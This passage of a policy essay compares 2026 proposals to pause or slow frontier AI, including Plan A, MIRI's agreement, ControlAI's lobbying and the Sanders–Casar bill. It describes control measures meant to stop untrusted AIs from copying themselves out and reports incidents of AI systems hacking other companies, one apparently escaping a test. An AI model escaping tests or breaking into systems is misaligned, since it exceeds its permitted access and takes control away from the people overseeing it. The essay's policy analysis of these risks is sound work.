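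The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones, 98.5% of which the forecasters think could be found. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Existing companies keep training models there, below a ceiling on ability that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The governments raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as able as the greatest human experts and set billions of them to work on alignment.

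Nobody would have to trust these AIs at first. The data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Once people were very certain the AIs were aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give them the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons, so that a leader could not launch missiles during a coup. People would still make policy. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten adds that if the AIs asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

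According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year even during this slowdown, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would pay everyone a dividend, which in Alexander's account starts at $25,000 a year in 2033.

Plan A gives a fuller account than MIRI of who would solve alignment and with what. It still has the problem of the exit condition, because the handover depends on people being very certain about alignment, and the forecasters need somebody to reach that certainty within a few years. The plan also depends on stopping at the right level, and AIs that match the best human researchers are already past the point at which Scher and colleagues would halt. They doubt that early AGIs could solve alignment quickly, and expect that the more capable ones that might do so would be more dangerous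 to build. They also doubt that anyone could be confident of getting honest work from an AI that was not already aligned, and call the approach an irresponsible gamble.

Cheating is the other weakness. Alexander assumes that China hides 1.5% of its chips and trains a military AI on them. Those chips would need more than a year to match a week of computing on the declared chips, and the forecasters think the project would take over a decade to become decisive. AI Futures Project puts its chance of success below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader replied that China might want to slow America down for its own sake, in which case signing the deal and cheating would benefit it even if the secret project failed. That is a reason to expect cheating, but a failed project would leave the United States no worse off than if China had complied.

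### How long is too long

The groups behind these plans accept that delay would do some harm. Aguirre writes that cures for disease will take longer without AGI and that this "is a real cost". He thinks this harm is small beside the risk, because people can wait until they know how to proceed safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. This argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for people who are old or ill now. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a 20-year halt. The halt would harm those who would have lived longer with faster AI, but they are only some of that billion, and nobody knows how many.

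Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, worries more about the agreement falling apart. He notes that the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Meanwhile, chips and training methods improve until a dangerous AI fits on hardware that anyone could hide. The chances of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent also add up over time. He concludes that people should wait decades at most. A supporter of Plan A added that the agreement often broke down in war games of long halts.

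Small yearly risks add up over such periods. If an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting ten years would be 74%, falling to 54% for 20 years and 22% for 50. The yearly risk could easily be lower than 3%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members made it permanent in 1995. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also had no end date, collapsed in 2019 when the United States withdrew.

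The consequences of a collapse matter as much as its likelihood. Under Plan A the world would already have AIs near the top human level and plenty of chips, so a race that restarted in 2036 could reach superintelligence very quickly. MIRI's agreement would restrict chip design and AI research as well as training, so a race restarted after 15 years would begin closer to where it stopped. Critics of the research ban tend to leave out this advantage.

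The rest of the disagreement is about how much each extra year would improve safety. Supporters of Plan A expect large gains from the first years of caution, especially if researchers can study and use very capable models. One said that rejecting the plan makes sense only for someone who is nearly sure that present alignment methods will fail. MIRI's staff are close to that view. Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They want an agreement that could last for decades, even if leaders later decide they need less time.

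Scher and colleagues also admit that a long halt could end badly even if no one broke its terms. Leaders might come to believe that a hidden project was close to superintelligence, and would then have to choose between letting it get there first and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

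## How governments are to be persuaded

Every plan described so far depends on governments being willing to carry it out. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that theirs had no such backing, but they expect support to grow as people learn how high researchers put the risk. Even Barten's treaty, which leaves companies alone until the danger is near, would require governments to commit themselves years beforehand.

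By 2026 some campaigners thought the field's greatest need was political will. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that an extra hour of AI governance work does more good if spent on advocacy than on research. The writer admits to having a stake in the answer, and cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities.

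### Speaking out and protesting

Leahy and colleagues ask ordinary people to speak publicly about the danger, organise with others and stop helping the race. The reader who found this small beside the threat also objected that someone willing to devote a whole career to the problem was unlikely to leave a good job to post online. The reader suggested citing people such as the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who may have achieved more by explaining the risk to the public and officials than through their technical safety research. About ten less famous people had recently left technical research to do the same. One co-author replied that the group had written mainly for newcomers, that it asks experienced readers to get in touch directly, and that a second version should suggest bigger projects.

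PauseAI organises protests. It held its first outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, and a year later members demonstrated in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. In June 2025 they protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter with the same accusation. Volunteers also lobby their own representatives, and one who started a local chapter reports some influence on a member of Congress's office.

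A critic of *The Compendium* wrote in 2024 that fewer than a dozen people attended PauseAI's protests and that the movement had no hope of getting what it wanted. The London letter shows that a small protest can reach lawmakers, but the lawmakers asked Google only to keep a promise, a much smaller demand than a pause.

The Future of Life Institute tried to show that support was much wider. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These conditions are close to PauseAI's. By January 2026 about 800 prominent people and more than 100,000 others had signed, according to Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The short statement is easy to sign because it leaves out the computing limits, inspectors and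 penalties that people disagree about.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan of 2025 targets lawmakers. Campaigners first write policies against superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it. They then explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, including ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Anyone can follow the plan without joining ControlAI. Countries would first pass their own laws and then press for a treaty.

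Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote *The Compendium*, came up with the plan. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks policy organisations wrongly assume the hard part is persuasion, and so worry too much about seeming respectable.

ControlAI also judges other people's plans by whether they deal with the whole problem. In a text preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*, it criticises groups that test AI for dangerous abilities, because finding such an ability doesn't make anyone act on it. The same objection applies to briefing lawmakers, who may come to understand the risk without having the power to do anything about it.

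In a British pilot lasting less than three months, ControlAI won the support of more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* reports that one of its advisers had met more than 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, nearly a third of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that the number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025. It had reached 125 by 5 May 2026.

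That last figure comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which also gives a count of the American meetings. The Canadian campaign is largely the work of one person, a former safety researcher. Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) gives its results after more than a year.

| Country | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters | Date of figures |
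|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 150 | 125 | May to June 2026 |
| Canada | More than 135 | More than 40 | 27 November 2026 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | – | May 2026 |

In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the British total as "over 125", and put the number of lawmakers briefed in those countries and Germany at more than 400.

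About half of the British politicians who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters signed afterward. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who don't, so ControlAI can't expect the same rate from the rest of Parliament. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

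The statement they signed is also much milder than *A Narrow Path*. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security but calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so an MP could sign it and still oppose a 20-year halt.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and rated it among the fastest, given its three or so full-time parliamentary staff. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and disclose this. Their comparison also suggests how much further there is to go. Friends of the Earth, whose campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, had the signatures of 412 MPs and a public that already accepted climate change.

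Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 documented meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The gap doesn't measure influence, because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. But the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a campaign that wins over only backbenchers will struggle to pass anything.

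### Britain: two debates and a bill

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the second debate, on the 29th, Lord Hunt asked the government about its plans to propose an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) is a useful test of Alfour's theory. Nearly every speaker had heard of the danger and took it seriously, but several still opposed a moratorium.

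Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general AI. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but saw no chance of one soon with Donald Trump as president. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that existing regulators would continue to deal with most AI where people use it, and declined to speculate about new laws.

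These speakers needed an answer to a practical objection rather than more information about the risk. Better verification might persuade Lord Tarassenko, but more briefings about extinction probably wouldn't.

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It was a national version of the kill switch that Miotti had suggested in 2023. By summer Sobel was encouraging the Lords to take it up.

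He followed it on 8 September with a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that ControlAI drafted the bill, which makes this the most direct case of a roadmap's demand reaching a parliament. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Even without government opposition, bills from individual MPs rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time.

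Burnham has moved towards the second request. On 30 November he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control, and said he wanted a G20 deal in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The AI Security Institute had found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The proposed deal could still mean almost anything. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

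### The United States: a bill, a public argument and an election

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, called in March for a moratorium on new data centres. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and they introduced the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

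Like MIRI's agreement, the ban would apply to AI well short of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could be easily modified to do so. Several of the roadmaps would call that AGI. An AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Companies would dispute whether their strongest agents of 2026 already met the first definition.

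The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This is the threshold PauseAI uses, and it is ten times MIRI's limit. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written clear rules, and companies would then need its permission to build or sell advanced AI. Congress could meet those conditions in a year or two without any progress on alignment, so someone who accepts MIRI's case would see the permanent ban as the important part and the pause as too short. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

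Between the announcement and the bill, the risk of extinction became a subject of public debate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that prominent people in AI had given similar odds for years.

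Coxon had stopped helping the race and spoken publicly, two of the things *The Compendium* asks for. But his warning spread much further after Hubinger, who had stayed, agreed with it. If everyone who worries about AI left the companies, the public would lose its most credible witnesses. The episode supports Alfour's view that many people had not heard of the risk. It also shows how much it matters who tells them, since campaigners had been quoting the same odds for years.

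Sanders's announcement came before this argument, so something else must have prompted it. In his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems. Sobel had also cited an OpenAI system that escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *The Compendium* had doubted that a warning shot would bring governments together. So far governments have not come together, but the warning shots did prompt lawmakers to propose a ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

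Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the American bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). A rival bipartisan proposal would have the government publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reported that progressives hoped to make the ban an issue for candidates, including those running for president in 2028.

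Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few races but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Candidates had campaigned mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so votes for them cannot be read as votes for a halt. Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it.

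By early December 2026, lawmakers in two countries had proposed a ban, but neither country had adopted one. Governments had not yet committed to the roadmaps' central demand, although the British prime minister now wanted some kind of international deal.

### Whether one country should go first

ControlAI wants national laws before a treaty, partly because a government can hardly enforce a treaty at home without them, and partly because an early rule can become a model for other countries. Lord Hunt gave the example of Britain's Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, nobody could keep one alive for much more than two days. Other countries later adopted the limit.

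Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the same debate that a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda kept developing AI. He argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide. That is wrong as long as the leading models need enormous data centres, though better training methods could make it true. China is a more serious worry than a terrorist group.

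A British ban would do little to stop superintelligence directly, because most of the leading companies are American and Google could move DeepMind's most advanced work out of London. Britain would also lose little by imposing one, and the ban's main value would be diplomatic. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome, Sobel admits that his bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own.

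An American ban would stop much more of the dangerous work, but MIRI estimates that the United States would lose its lead in about six months if it acted alone. Sanders's bill tries to reduce this problem by making it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Export controls might provide some extra time.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. If everyone takes that position, nobody stops, but a parliament could avoid this by passing a ban that takes effect only when the United States and China pass theirs. The first country to legislate would then risk nothing. Sanders's pause, by contrast, would start at once.

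Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can agree quickly, saying that every country signed it within two years. The protocol took effect in 1989, but full membership took far longer, so it is a better precedent for starting with a few willing countries than for fast universal agreement.

MIRI, like PauseAI, would start with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their bestseller to make the danger widely known, and Scher and colleagues then drafted an agreement that leaders could adopt when they were ready, under which the two countries would halt together. ControlAI's results are easier to measure, because its supporters can be counted, while nobody knows how many officials MIRI's book has persuaded. But even many supporters in London and Ottawa do little to bring Washington and Beijing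 closer to an agreement.

ControlAI's four countries also don't include China, where its method would be hard to use. Briefing elected politicians, writing to a representative and protesting outside an office all depend on the government answering to voters. MIRI's book and draft agreement could reach Chinese officials and scientists, and foreign governments can offer Beijing reasons to join a treaty. But none of the campaigns described here has a comparable way of building support inside China for a halt.
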